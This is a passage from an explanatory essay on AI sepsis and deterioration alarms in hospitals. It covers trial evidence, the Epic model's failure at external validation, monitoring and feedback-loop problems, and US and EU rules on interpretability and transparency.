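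Both groups had the alarm, so the study compares staff responses. Staff respond faster when sepsis is obvious. Suppose that 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm the alarm for 80 of the obvious cases and 20 of the confusing ones. Even if the alarm has no effect, 12% of the patients whose alarms were quickly confirmed will die, compared with 18% of the others. Adjusting for severity removes this difference only if the records include what made the symptoms confusing.

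In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rate the study at serious risk of bias. Suchi Saria, a co-author of the study, founded the company that developed TREWS, according to Scientific American.

A better design without randomisation is to introduce an alarm at some hospitals before others. Taj and colleagues describe a study that did this at 19 American hospitals, using a model to identify patients who were getting worse on general wards. Among patients whose scores were high enough to set off the alarm, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals that had switched it on. Nurses in a remote office reviewed these scores too.

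### What randomised trials have found

Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 that had a comparison group and in which clinicians used an AI tool on current patients. They found nine outside closed intensive care units, six of them randomised. All three non-randomised studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of the randomised studies did.

The exception, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, is the best evidence yet for London's view. In this trial, an AI system read patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to those at high risk. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease when doctors received the alert and 2.4% when they did not. The investigators report that flagged patients received more intensive care, but they cannot yet say precisely how the alert prevented deaths. A hospital could reasonably use such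 a tool without knowing what the AI detects in a tracing, as long as its patients resemble those in the trial.

For sepsis, the trials mostly show faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of septic patients in a Thai emergency department received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alarm, against about 60% with usual care. A newer trial tested an AI that checks charts and shows doctors which steps of sepsis treatment they have missed. Doctors met the American standard for 82.9% of patients with this feedback and 70.1% without it, but Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant difference in deaths.

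Alerts can sometimes help patients even without a good model. In an American trial with 598 emergency patients, doctors and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, the one that performed so poorly in Michigan. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacists' involvement may have helped as much as the model's predictions.

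Even a score that a nurse can work out in her head may save lives. In the SCREEN trial, described by Critical Care Reviews, five hospitals switched on an alarm ward by ward in random order. The alarm was based on qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. The investigators reported that the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alarm. None of these trials compared a deep network with such a simple score, so they do not show that hospitals need opaque models to get this benefit.

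Evidence from intensive care itself is limited. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a machine-learning alarm reduced deaths, but the trial had only 142 patients.

### The Epic model's hidden failure

Epic built and tested its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (June 2021), reported an AUC of only 0.63 and found that the alarm missed about two-thirds of the septic patients.

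The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment and which give little information about when an illness began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

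Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83; the 0.47 counts only predictions made before treatment began. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alarms in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

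The Michigan team found the failure without inspecting the model's weights, as supporters of testing would hope. But they tested the model on patients from December 2018 to October 2019, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time they published. Many patients had received misleading scores by then, and low scores may have reassured some doctors.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results were published. Epic had released a second version in 2022, and in 2026 Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the first at all four health systems they studied. Testing protects patients only if someone has the authority and the motive to act on the results, and Duke had given a committee that job before launch.

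The first model was only a logistic regression, so deep learning did not cause this failure. Researchers complained that Epic kept the model's workings secret. Singh called for open models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless. Publishing the definition of sepsis would have helped more than publishing the weights, because a hospital that knew the definition used billing codes would have had good reason to test the timing of the alarms before relying on them.

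The second version also shows why each hospital needs to test the model on its own patients. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. The model is also unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis before the model could give them a usable score, and the researchers excluded them when calculating its AUC.

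### What a good average can hide

A model can do well overall in a large test while missing many of the patients in a small group. COMPOSER's alarm setting was meant to catch 80% of septic patients. Suppose that one septic patient in 200 has had an organ transplant and the model catches only half of these patients. The San Diego study would have included about six of them, and missing three instead of one or two would barely change the overall figure. Even a researcher who looked at this group separately could not be sure that the model did worse on it, because a model that catches 80% of such patients would miss three or more of six about 10% of the time.

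The researcher also has to know which groups to check. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major unexplained differences. Hospitals record many other characteristics that could matter, and some that matter may not be recorded. The pneumonia team had the same problem when they wondered what their network had learned about pregnant women.

As a partial safeguard, COMPOSER compares each patient's data with its training cases and labels the patient "indeterminate" if the data are too unfamiliar (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). This avoids some bad predictions, but it leaves patients with the most unfamiliar data without any prediction. The check would not have caught the asthma error, because the pneumonia records included plenty of patients with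 asthma.

### When practice changes

The San Diego team also monitors COMPOSER after launch. A dashboard checks whether the median of each input stays within its usual range, and every two weeks the team recalculates how many septic patients the model catches and how many of its alarms are correct. If performance falls below a set limit, the team retrains the model.

This should catch a broken laboratory feed or a sudden change in testing. A gradual decline in the share of correct alarms is harder to detect. The two departments had about 235 alarms a month, or roughly 110 in two weeks. If a fifth are correct, as in earlier tests, the team should count about 22 correct alarms, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 14 to 30. If the share fell to 15%, the average count would be about 16, which is still within that range. Combining several months of counts would reveal the decline, but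 patients would be exposed to the worse model in the meantime.

Someone who understood the model could sometimes act sooner, as in the earlier example of a hospital that starts testing everyone's lactate. They may not need to follow the model's whole calculation. A list of its inputs and a test on old records with extra lactate orders added might be enough.

### Models that change their own results

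A model can look worse when its alarms help doctors save patients. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would die with ordinary care, but doctors respond to the alarms and only 20 die. Monitoring will show that the death rate among flagged patients has halved, so the model will appear to be failing. If the hospital retrains it on these patients' records, the new version will rate similar patients as lower risk and may stop flagging them. Doctors may then stop giving the extra care that prevented the deaths. As in the asthma problem, effective care makes high-risk patients look low-risk in the records, but here the model's own alarms prompted that care.

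An alarm can also make its model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alarm prompts doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics to five others who turn out to have a different illness. If those five also have failing organs, an automatic definition of sepsis may count them as cases, which would raise the measured share of correct alarms from 20% to 25%. Wong and colleagues could not rule this out for Epic's second model, because the hospitals already relied on the alarms for patient care and could not run both versions silently.

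More data of the same kind will not solve either problem. A hospital could hide the alarm for a small random share of patients and compare their outcomes with everyone else's, but once staff believe the alarm saves lives, they may consider this unethical. Doctors could instead review a sample of charts without knowing the model's predictions. This helps with doubtful diagnoses but cannot show who would have died without treatment.

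Readable models have an advantage here. After each retraining, a doctor could look at the new curves and ask why a dangerous condition now lowers the predicted risk. With a deep network, she would have to think of the condition first and then test the network's response to it.

### What the law requires

American law lets evidence of performance stand in for understanding, at least in part. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that fails this condition can still be sold if its maker meets the FDA's requirements for devices. In guidance from 2022, the FDA treated alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis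 as devices. The review condition comes closest to what Lipton calls informativeness, because it requires reasons that a doctor can weigh against her own knowledge. It does not require simulatability, and the statute sets no standard for how faithful the reasons must be to the model's calculation.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing a system must also understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override it. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act's idea of interpretability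 is close to appropriate reliance, and a deep network could meet that standard with clear instructions, known error rates and trained staff.

A third approach is to require facts about a model instead of an account of its reasoning. Since January 2025, a US health department rule has required makers of certified health record software to provide such facts about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data and the results of any outside tests. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement. The rule does not assume any of Lipton's definitions, since a company can comply without anyone understanding how its model reaches a prediction. It addresses secrecy, the main obstacle with Epic's first model, but not the opacity of a deep network.
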